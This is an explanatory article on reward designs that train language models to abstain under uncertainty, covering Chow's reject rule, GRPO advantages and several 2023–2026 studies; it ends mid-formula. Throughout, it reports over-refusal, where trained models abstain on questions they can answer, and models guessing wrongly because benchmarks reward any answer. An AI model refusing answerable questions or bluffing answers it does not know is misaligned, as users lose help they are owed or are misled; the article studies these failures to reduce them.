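# Reward designs for language models that decline to answer under uncertainty

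## What it means to train a model to decline

A large language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. When asked a factual question, it nearly always produces something that looks like an answer, whether or not that writing contained the fact. A model abstains when it declines to answer, usually with words such as "I don't know", because it does not know or because the question has no determinable answer. Researchers have been training models to abstain since at least 2023. Most recent attempts use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's responses and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. An important choice in designing such training is what score to give "I don't know".

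### Why a guess beats silence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

A model asked for someone's birthday could give the right date, a wrong date, or "I don't know". Suppose a grader gives 1 point for the right date and 0 for anything else. This is a binary reward, which gives one score for a correct answer and a single lower score for everything else, including declining. A random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while declining earns 0. If the model knows that the birthday falls in autumn, its chance improves to about 1 in 91. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns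 p points on average, so guessing scores higher than declining whenever p is above 0. Lowering the bottom score from 0 to −1 doesn't change this, because declining then also scores −1.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice when a correct response earns one point and a wrong response or an abstention earns zero. This holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. If some response on a finite list must earn the point, at least one has a nonzero chance of earning it, so giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining.

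The proof concerns a test-taker who wants points, and a language model is not obviously one. According to Kalai and colleagues, the proof is relevant to language models because developers choose data, algorithms and finished models by benchmark scores. A model that always guesses when unsure scores higher on accuracy than an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

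Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a real example of such a pair in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. The company's older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini therefore scored higher on accuracy, though it made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini's lower score did not mean it was less able to answer correctly, because when both models were told that only correct answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

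A language model would still make factual errors if its training text contained no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to predict text should get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least about equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 75%. A penalty of 1 lowers this confidence threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Several national exams have already penalized wrong answers, and the new part of their proposal is telling the model the penalty.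 When the penalty is hidden, a model that answers freely and one that often declines can each score best under some penalty, and developers have no way to agree on which penalty is correct.

They tested the idea with a crude safeguard that asks a model twice, has it compare the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. With no scoring rules stated, the safeguard reduced the errors of four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) but also reduced their accuracy, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%. A developer judging it by accuracy would reject it. When each question stated its scoring, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers. This held even at a penalty of zero, where the second step picked the better answer instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse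 than always replying "I don't know".

That experiment is good evidence that scoreboards discourage caution and that stating the rules removes this effect. It involved no training, however, so it doesn't show what happens when a model is trained on the same rewards. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people seldom attach a confidence threshold to everyday questions.

### Unknown, unanswerable and harmful

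"I don't know" can be the right reply for two reasons. A question may be unknown to a particular model, meaning that an answer exists but the model does not reliably produce it. Or it may be unanswerable, meaning that nobody could settle it from what is given. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of abstention, used test questions of both kinds. One asks what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in (physics). Another asks for the typical lifespan in the wild of the Leogoteo, an animal that does not exist.

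In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evaluated their models on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests with six categories: unknown answers, false premises, subjective questions, unclear intent, missing context, and stale information. Most of these categories describe the question and would hold for any model. Stale information is a borderline case because it depends on when the model's training text ends.

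The right reward design depends on whether a question is unanswerable or the model just doesn't know the answer. An unanswerable question can carry a permanent label that marks abstention as correct, so even a binary reward can encourage abstaining. For example, "I don't know" is the listed answer to some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias. When the model may simply not know the answer, there is no such label. The designer has to sample the model to find out whether it knows, and the result can go out of date as training changes the model.

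In their responses, models also confuse their own uncertainty with a question being unanswerable. One of Zhang and colleagues' models, asked where the French architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, replied that this was impossible to know. The model was right to be unsure, but the answer is known to be Paris. Automatic graders may miss this kind of error. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a second language model to sort responses into "answer", "abstain" and "unanswerable", and its instructions call for "unanswerable" whenever the response claims there is too little information, whether or not the claim is true.

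A model may also decline because a request is harmful, whether or not it could answer correctly. Research papers use "refusal" both for this and for abstention, which is declining because the model is uncertain. From here on, "refusal" always means abstention.

### How the training works

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, which is easy to compute for factual or mathematical questions. The training set holds a reference answer for every question, and a program or a second language model checks the response against it. The model samples its text at random from its probabilities, so it can give different responses to the same question, and some score higher than others. Training shifts the probabilities towards the higher-scoring responses.

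Most of the studies of abstention rewards use an algorithm called GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how high a score to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of responses to one question, scores each, and takes the group's average as the expected score. It then subtracts this average from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The outcome is the response's advantage:

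advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes each token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a cap on the size of each update. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, while Pan and colleagues sampled eight.

Suppose we ask a model where Le Bas died and sample a group of eight answers. The model says "Paris" twice, "Lyon" three times and "I don't know" three times. With a binary reward, each "Paris" earns 1 because it is correct, and every other answer earns 0. The group's mean reward is therefore 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433.

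| Response | Samples | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| "Lyon" | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The algorithm penalizes the admission of ignorance exactly as much as the wrong city. Variants of the algorithm change the size of these numbers but not their signs. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that some variants, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO, skip the division. Most of the runs in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compare each response's reward with the mean reward of the other seven, which here would give +0.86 for "Paris" and −0.29 for the rest.

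Now suppose that none of the samples names the right city: five say "Lyon" and three say "I don't know". Every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The group provides no training signal, and the five wrong answers are not discouraged. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics, filters out such groups.

Under a binary reward, abstaining always gets the lowest possible score, so it can never beat its group's average. Whenever the group contains a right answer, abstaining falls below the average, and training discourages it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search for their answers, criticizes the binary reward for failing to supervise abstention, which slightly understates the problem.

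In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO and a binary reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In the run whose progress they plot, abstention fell to zero early on. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B got 38.7% of the questions right and 55.3% wrong and abstained on 6.0%. Afterwards it got 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong. Its errors fell because it had learned to produce more right answers and had little abstention to lose. Qwen2.5-7B had been abstaining on 32.5% of the questions. Its right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong ones rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. A likely reason is that training reinforces attempting an answer on questions the model sometimes gets right, and the habit carries over to questions it never gets right.

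If abstaining earned a higher reward than a wrong answer, the group with no right answers would push the model towards abstaining, and the model could end up abstaining too often. Many training set-ups limit drift of any kind with a KL anchor, which penalises the model for moving its response probabilities away from those of the model it started from. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 in Pan and colleagues' runs and zero in *Reasoning Curriculum*. Che and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the anchor becomes ineffective just as a model moves towards refusing everything.

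### Earlier methods

The first attempts taught abstention by example. For *R-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues ran a model once over its training questions and split the questions by whether it answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on the reference answers, adding "I am sure" for questions it had answered correctly and "I am unsure" for the rest. Only a variant, R-Tuning-R, replaced the answer with a phrase such as "I don't know", but later papers often describe the whole method that way. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) is an exception and uses the original form of R-Tuning as a comparison.

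R-Tuning models declined between 87% and 99% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, while ordinarily fine-tuned models declined at most 35%. On a set of factual questions, the R-Tuning-R version of LLaMA-7B attempted 44% and got 86% of those right. An ordinarily fine-tuned model attempted all of the questions and got 64% right.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, trained on preferences instead of examples. Their method, RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback), samples a model several times per question and builds a ranked pair of responses based on how many samples are right. If all are right, the pair ranks a right answer above a refusal. If only some are right, it ranks a right answer above a wrong one. If none are right, it ranks a refusal above a wrong answer. The method trains a separate reward model on these pairs, then uses PPO to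 train the language model on the reward model's scores.

On arithmetic, RLKF raised the selective accuracy of Llama 2-Chat 7B, meaning the share of attempted questions it got right, from 37.8% to 72.8%. The share of all questions it got right fell from 36.1% to 31.9%. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also tried a simple reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for refusing and −1 for a wrong answer, which later work widely adopted. With this reward, the model's selective accuracy was only 46.0%.

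Both methods assess what the model knows before the final training begins, and the abstention they teach can carry over to other tasks. Gao and colleagues applied a relabelling version of R-Tuning to Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model had answered 81.7% of these correctly before the training, but abstained on 87.8% afterward.

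Reinforcement learning has not removed over-refusal, which is abstaining on questions that the model should answer under the reward's own threshold. Che and colleagues saw it set in within ten training steps. A forced answer is the opposite fault, a guess that the model makes because the reward scores abstaining lower than a wrong answer. A false claim of ignorance is an "I don't know" in response to a question the model can reliably answer, and the term doesn't imply intent. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model trained with a heavy penalty for errors abstained on at least 99% of 500 school mathematics problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

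## Work out the confidence threshold a reward implies

The same abstention can be sensible under one reward and an over-refusal under another. A designer can work out which it is before training, because the scores for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers together imply a confidence threshold.

Let a correct answer pay c, silence pay a, and a wrong answer pay w, where c is greater than w. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering pays pc + (1 − p)w on average, while abstaining always pays a. Answering is the better choice when the first amount exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

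p > (a − w) / (c − w)

The numerator is the reward for abstaining minus the reward for a wrong answer, and the denominator is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one. If abstaining gets the same reward as a wrong answer, as it does under a binary reward, the threshold is zero. If abstaining gets the same reward as a right answer, the threshold is 100%, and answering never increases the expected reward.

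### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 at the Burroughs Corporation, for machines that read magnetic-ink characters on checks and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise could make a character ambiguous, so Chow allowed the machine to reject it instead of naming it. He gave each outcome a cost, which could be in dollars, and looked for the decisions with the lowest average cost. He returned to the problem at IBM in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints his 1957 and 1970 papers.

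Chow's ideal machine computes the probability of every possible character given the scanned signal. It takes the most probable one and rejects the item if that probability is below 1 − t, where

t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

If each cost is replaced with a reward of the opposite sign, 1 − t becomes the threshold above. Rejected items were scanned again or sent to a person.

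Chow showed that no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer items. He also showed that t is the rate at which extra rejections remove errors. At a threshold of 80%, t is 0.2, so the next five rejections remove one error and four correct readings. As the threshold rises, each further error takes more rejections to remove, so removing the last few errors means rejecting many correct readings.

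A threshold can also be too low to have any effect. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated Chow's rule for a choice between two classes and considered only thresholds of at least 50%. The more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 50%, so a lower threshold would never cause a rejection. With four options, the same is true of any threshold below 25%.

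### Thresholds of the common designs

The table shows the threshold the formula gives for several rewards. The last column gives the error penalty λ that would produce the same threshold if a correct answer scored 1 and declining to answer scored 0.

| Correct | Silence | Wrong | Threshold | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% | 0.33 |
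| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 65% | 1.86 |
| 1 | 0 | −5 | 83% | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 99% | 100 |
| 1 | a | −1 | (1 + a)/2 | (1 + a)/(1 − a) |
| 1 | 0 | −λ | λ/(1 + λ) | λ |
| 1 − τ | 0 | −τ | τ | τ/(1 − τ) |

Many designs give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, perhaps because these values look neutral. Pan and colleagues point out that this fixes the confidence threshold at 50% however hard the questions are, and they instead vary the reward for declining from question to question.

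*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and tested rewards for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.3 on four-option medical questions. These rewards imply confidence thresholds from 25% to 65%. At the lowest setting, an ideal reward-maximizing model has no reason to abstain, because its best guess among four options has at least a 25% chance of being right. The prompt instructed the model to answer only if certain, which is much stricter than any of these thresholds.

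In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) fixed the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for wrong answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses the form in the last row, which sets the rewards directly from the threshold τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. This implies the same threshold as earning 1 for a correct answer and losing 5.67 for a wrong one.

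### Rewards for silence and penalties for errors

A perfect maximizer would respond to a reward for abstaining just as it would to an equivalent penalty for mistakes. Adding a constant to all three rewards leaves both differences in the formula unchanged. Multiplying all three by a positive number scales both differences equally, so the fraction stays the same.

Any reward in which silence pays less than a correct answer can therefore be rewritten with silence at 0. Subtract a from each payment, then divide by c − a. The correct answer now pays 1, silence pays 0, and the penalty for an error is

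λ = (a − w) / (c − a)

A reward scheme might give 1 for a correct answer, 0.3 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.3 from each reward gives 0.7, 0 and −1.3, and dividing by 0.7 then gives 1, 0 and about −1.86. The original and rescaled rewards both imply a confidence threshold of 65%. Raising only the reward for declining would raise the threshold.

Some of these changes don't affect GRPO either. Subtracting the group's mean removes any constant added to every reward, even if the constant differs between questions, because each group contains responses to only one question. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale.

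The eight responses about where Le Bas died show this. The payments 1, 0, −1 and the payments 1, 0.5, 0 both imply a threshold of 50%, and they give the following results:

| Response | Samples | Reward minus mean (1, 0, −1) | Reward minus mean (1, 0.5, 0) | Advantage under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 2 | +1.125 | +0.5625 | +1.44 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | +0.125 | +0.0625 | +0.16 |
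| "Lyon" | 3 | −0.875 | −0.4375 | −1.12 |

Under the binary reward, "I don't know" had an advantage of −0.58. Here its advantage is slightly positive, because only two of the five attempts (40%) were right, which is below the threshold. In general, declining to answer scores above the group's average whenever the share of correct attempts is below the threshold.

In variants that skip the division, adding a constant to the reward still has no effect on the advantages, but changing its scale does. In the example, their advantages would be half as large under the second reward as under the first, so each update would be smaller and any KL anchor would be stronger relative to the reward. Moving a reward from one algorithm to another can therefore change the training considerably even if the threshold stays the same.

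The equivalence also requires the same change to apply to every part of the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues deduct a further 0.5λ for a badly formatted response. If a designer added 1 to the rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors but not for badly formatted responses, the relative penalty for bad formatting would increase.

### A worked example

Suppose a model faces ten questions and has an accurate estimate of its probability p of answering each one correctly. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and declining scores 0, then answering a question scores (1 + λ)p − λ on average. The table shows this average for penalties of λ = 1 and λ = 4, which set confidence thresholds of 50% and 80%.

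| Chance of being right | Average score for answering, λ = 1 | Average score for answering, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.90 | +0.75 |
| 90% | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 85% | +0.70 | +0.25 |
| 75% | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| 70% | +0.40 | −0.50 |
| 60% | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 55% | +0.10 | −1.25 |
| 40% | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 30% | −0.40 | −2.50 |
| 10% | −0.80 | −3.50 |

The best policy answers the questions with positive scores and abstains on the rest. It answers the first seven questions at λ = 1 and the first three at λ = 4. The next table compares these policies with answering every question. Coverage is the share of questions the model attempts.

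| Questions answered | Coverage | Expected right | Expected wrong | Selective accuracy | Total score, λ = 1 | Total score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 30% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 90% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| First seven | 70% | 5.3 | 1.7 | 76% | 3.6 | −1.5 |
| All ten | 100% | 6.1 | 3.9 | 61% | 2.2 | −9.5 |

When the penalty λ rises from 1 to 4, the model gives up 2.6 expected right answers to avoid 1.4 expected wrong ones, which gives it a higher expected score under the new penalty. The policy that was best at λ = 1 scores below zero at λ = 4, which is worse than abstaining on everything.

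Both of the best policies have selective accuracy well above the threshold, because selective accuracy averages over all the answers given, while the threshold applies to the weakest answer worth giving. An 80% threshold is therefore not a target of 80% accuracy.

The average can also hide bad decisions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows that a model scores above zero exactly when its selective accuracy exceeds the threshold. At λ = 1, answering all ten questions meets this condition, since the selective accuracy is 61% and the threshold is 50%, but it scores 1.4 points less than the best policy. The three least certain answers lose points, and gains on the easier questions offset this loss.

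### Choosing the penalty from costs

Mohamadi and colleagues give λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis as examples. The formula depends on what happens after the model abstains as well as on how bad an error is, and 100 seems natural if λ reflects only how bad the error is.

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs $100, and handing the question to a person costs $5. Chow's formula gives t = 5/100, so the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 5%. The confidence threshold is therefore 95%, and λ is (100 − 5)/5, or 19. If the person charged $10, the threshold would fall to 90% and λ to 9, even though an error would still cost $100.

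When correct answers cost nothing, the penalty λ should be the cost of an error divided by the cost of handing the question over, minus one. A penalty of 1 therefore fits a task where an error costs twice as much as handing over, and a penalty of 100 fits one where it costs 101 times as much. Some medical questions may justify a penalty of 100, but if a wrong diagnosis costs $10,000 and a specialist's opinion costs $500, λ should be 19.

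Checking an answer also takes time or money. Mohamadi and colleagues include this in λ and note that verification can take milliseconds for trivia and hours for a formal proof. Suppose a user can check any answer for $1, the check catches every error, and the user pays a person $5 for an answer whenever the model is wrong or declines. A right answer then costs the user $1, declining costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $6. The threshold is only 20%, because a wrong answer costs just $1 more than declining. If checking cost $5 as well, even a right answer would save the user nothing, and the threshold would be 100%.

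A designer can also set the reward for declining according to what the user gets instead of an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a fixed positive reward for stopping and describes it as the usefulness of the fallback, which may be a refusal or a handover to something else. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the fallback is a person who is right 90% of the time and whose time costs the equivalent of 0.2. Declining is then worth 0.7, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above 70%. If nobody takes over, a refusal is worth much less and the threshold is lower.

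*Knowing When to Quit* also treats this reward as a setting to adjust until the model abstains at the desired rate. This is convenient, but a reward chosen to produce 20% abstention may not match the value of any fallback, and the threshold it implies may be wrong for the people using the model.

### When the model misjudges its chances

Chow assumed that the relevant probabilities were known, and he admitted that realistic estimates of the noise were hard to get. The same difficulty applies to language models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the reward gives the model an incentive to answer when its chance of success is above the threshold, but does not ensure that the model estimates that chance accurately.

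Suppose the model in the worked example overestimates its chance of being right on every question by 15 percentage points, capped at 100%. At λ = 4 it would also answer the 75% and 70% questions, because it would estimate them at 90% and 85%. Its expected score would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. At λ = 1 the same mistake adds only the 40% question and lowers the score from 3.6 to 3.4, so in this example overestimating reduces the score much more when the penalty is high.

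If the model's confidence is off in the same way on every topic, the designer can correct for it by changing the threshold. At λ = 4, requiring an apparent confidence above 95% would restore the best policy. But no single threshold works if the model is, for example, overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that, in pattern recognition, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The paper reports that this worked better on remote-sensing images from several sensors. Separate thresholds can correct errors that differ between classes, but they cannot help if the model gives the same confidence to right and wrong answers in the same class.

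Even a model that accurately judges its chance of being right might not answer and decline at the right times after training. Chow's rule assumes an ideal chooser that picks the option with the higher average reward. Training instead adjusts a network in small steps, and a step taken on one question can change how the model handles others. The drift towards refusal that Che and colleagues describe can therefore spread to questions the model should answer under Chow's rule.

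## Pay a fixed reward for silence or fine wrong answers

The simplest reward designs for abstention use the same three values for every question, one each for a correct answer, a wrong answer and silence. Rewarding silence and penalizing errors are interchangeable in theory, so the designer only has to choose how confident the model should be before it answers. In most experiments these rewards reduce wrong answers, but results are much less consistent on how often a model abstains at a given setting.

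### Three rewards instead of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same models under two rewards in *TruthRL*. Both gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but "I don't know" earned −1 under the binary reward and 0 under the ternary reward.

They explain the difference with a group of two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer. Under the binary reward, both score −1, so the group provides no training signal. Under the ternary reward, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

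As in the Le Bas example, abstaining falls below the group's average reward only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. Wei and colleagues are therefore not quite accurate when they also describe any group with a correct answer as discouraging abstention. Their description does hold on average, since abstention became rarer over training in groups that contained a correct answer and more common in groups that did not.

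Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). The table shows averages over the four sets when the models could consult retrieved documents.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
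| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

With the ternary reward, Llama's share of right answers was about 8 points lower than with the binary reward, and its share of wrong answers was 29 points lower. The two versions differed most on a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. The ternary version abstained on 84.5% of them and got the rest wrong, while the binary version got nearly all of them wrong.

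Wei and colleagues rank methods by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. By this measure, the ternary reward beat all seven alternatives in 14 of 16 comparisons. R-Tuning did slightly better in the other two, where Qwen answered from memory. The alternatives included RLKF, the method of Xu and colleagues, who had found it better than the same ternary reward. Xu and colleagues used arithmetic and PPO in their tests, so which method does better may depend on the task or the algorithm.

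On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, every method scored below zero, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher than all of them.

Ternary training did not make Llama much more cautious on a different subject. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the ternary version abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, up from 83.0% before training. The R-Tuning version abstained on 91.3%.

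Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for silence and concluded that 0 gives the best balance. But their measure, right answers minus wrong ones, is the same as the reward with silence at 0, so this conclusion is less interesting than it looks. The next table gives their results for Llama on CRAG, along with each version's score at the error penalties that match the other two settings.

| Reward for silence | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 1/3 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
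|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 50.1 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 45.2 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer gains, the version trained with a reward of 0.5 scores best of the three. The version trained at −0.5 does not score best even under the penalty that matches its training reward, though the gap is small and each setting was run only once.

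In another experiment, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, labeled the question unknown if none was right, and gave a full point for abstaining on unknown questions. This raised the average score from 4.5 to 11.7 under the binary reward but lowered it from 25.6 to 23.2 under the ternary reward. They suspect that the list of unknown questions went out of date as the model changed.

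In the other experiment, a simple rule replaced the language model that graded the answers. The trained model then abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right, probably because the rule rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. If so, correct answers would often have gone unrewarded, and abstaining would have earned more reward than answering.

### Stating a penalty without training on it

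Training would be unnecessary if a model could read a penalty in its instructions and adjust to it. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told each model that a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked it to maximize its expected score. The questions came from GSM8K, MedQA (US medical licensing questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

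On GSM8K, the models rarely abstained at any penalty. On MedQA, none abstained on any of the 1,273 questions, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 100, a model with a 6% error rate averages about −5 points per question, whereas it would have scored 0 by always abstaining.

In one transcript, DeepSeek-V3 came close to abstaining. Facing a penalty of 5 and an ambiguous problem about two salaries, it concluded that "I don't know" was the safest reply and wrote it down. It then continued with "But if forced to choose..." and gave a wrong number.

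GPQA was a partial exception. GPT-4o's abstention rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. But a penalty of 100 implies a confidence threshold of 99%, and the models' accuracy on GPQA ranged from 24% to 74%, so even GPT-4o should have abstained far more often.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. The GPQA results suggest a weaker conclusion, that prompts have some effect when questions are visibly hard. The models they tested are old, but the four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, so the problem is not limited to older models.

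### Raising the penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues next put the penalty into the training reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Each puzzle had five to seven characters, and about a third used much more complicated statements than the rest. Separate runs used λ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 and were otherwise nearly identical.

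At λ = 0 the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. At λ = 1, 2 and 5 it abstained on roughly 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, and Mohamadi and colleagues report an error rate below 2%. In a separate evaluation, the λ = 1 model got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves about 3% wrong, still a large improvement on 15%.

In the λ = 10 run, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around training step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. Anyone who stopped the run at the earlier point would have concluded that the penalty was far too high. The final model got more than 99% of the puzzles it attempted right.

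At λ = 20 the model abstained on every puzzle and never recovered, even though a better policy was available. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while always abstaining earns 0. The formula therefore doesn't explain the failure, which must have come from the way training proceeded.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

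| λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one point. Raising it from 1 to 2 reduced errors by only a fifth of a point and right answers by nearly two points, so the λ = 1 model scores higher even when the penalty is 2. In the study's own comparison, the model trained at a given penalty scored best at that penalty in three of five cases.

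Results were worse on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Qwen3-1.7B got 50.1% right at λ = 0. Its coverage fell to 54% at λ = 1, 21% at λ = 2 and 7% at λ = 5, while its selective accuracy rose to 59%, 76% and 87%. At λ = 10 it abstained on 99.6% of questions, which may be close to the best policy, because the threshold there is 91% and none of the medical models reached that accuracy even on the questions they attempted.

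High selective accuracy doesn't show that a model abstained on the right questions. To check this, Mohamadi and colleagues tested how well the λ = 0 model did on the MATH problems where a penalized model usually abstained. On the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model avoided, the λ = 0 model was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% on the whole set. That is below the 50% threshold, so abstaining was correct on average. On the 878 problems that the λ = 10 model avoided, the λ = 0 model was right 75.2% of the time. That is also below the threshold for λ = 10, but abstaining on these problems meant giving up many right answers.

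Some abstentions were plainly mistaken. The λ = 0 model solved one logic puzzle in 84% of its attempts, but the λ = 1 model abstained on the same puzzle 53% of the time.

### The format penalty

A second penalty may be part of the explanation. Mohamadi and colleagues cut off every response at 4,096 tokens. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B hit this limit on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. A response without a final answer, which cannot be graded, lost λ for being wrong and a further 0.5λ for its format.

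The extra penalty for an unreadable answer grows with λ so that it stays noticeable. At λ = 20, a readable wrong answer loses 20 points and an unreadable one loses 30. With a fixed extra penalty of 0.5, the losses would be 20 and 20.5, and the model would have little incentive to finish within the limit.

The extra penalty also raises the confidence threshold for long problems. Suppose the model's only way of failing is to run out of space. Answering then earns p − 1.5λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

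p > 1.5λ / (1 + 1.5λ)

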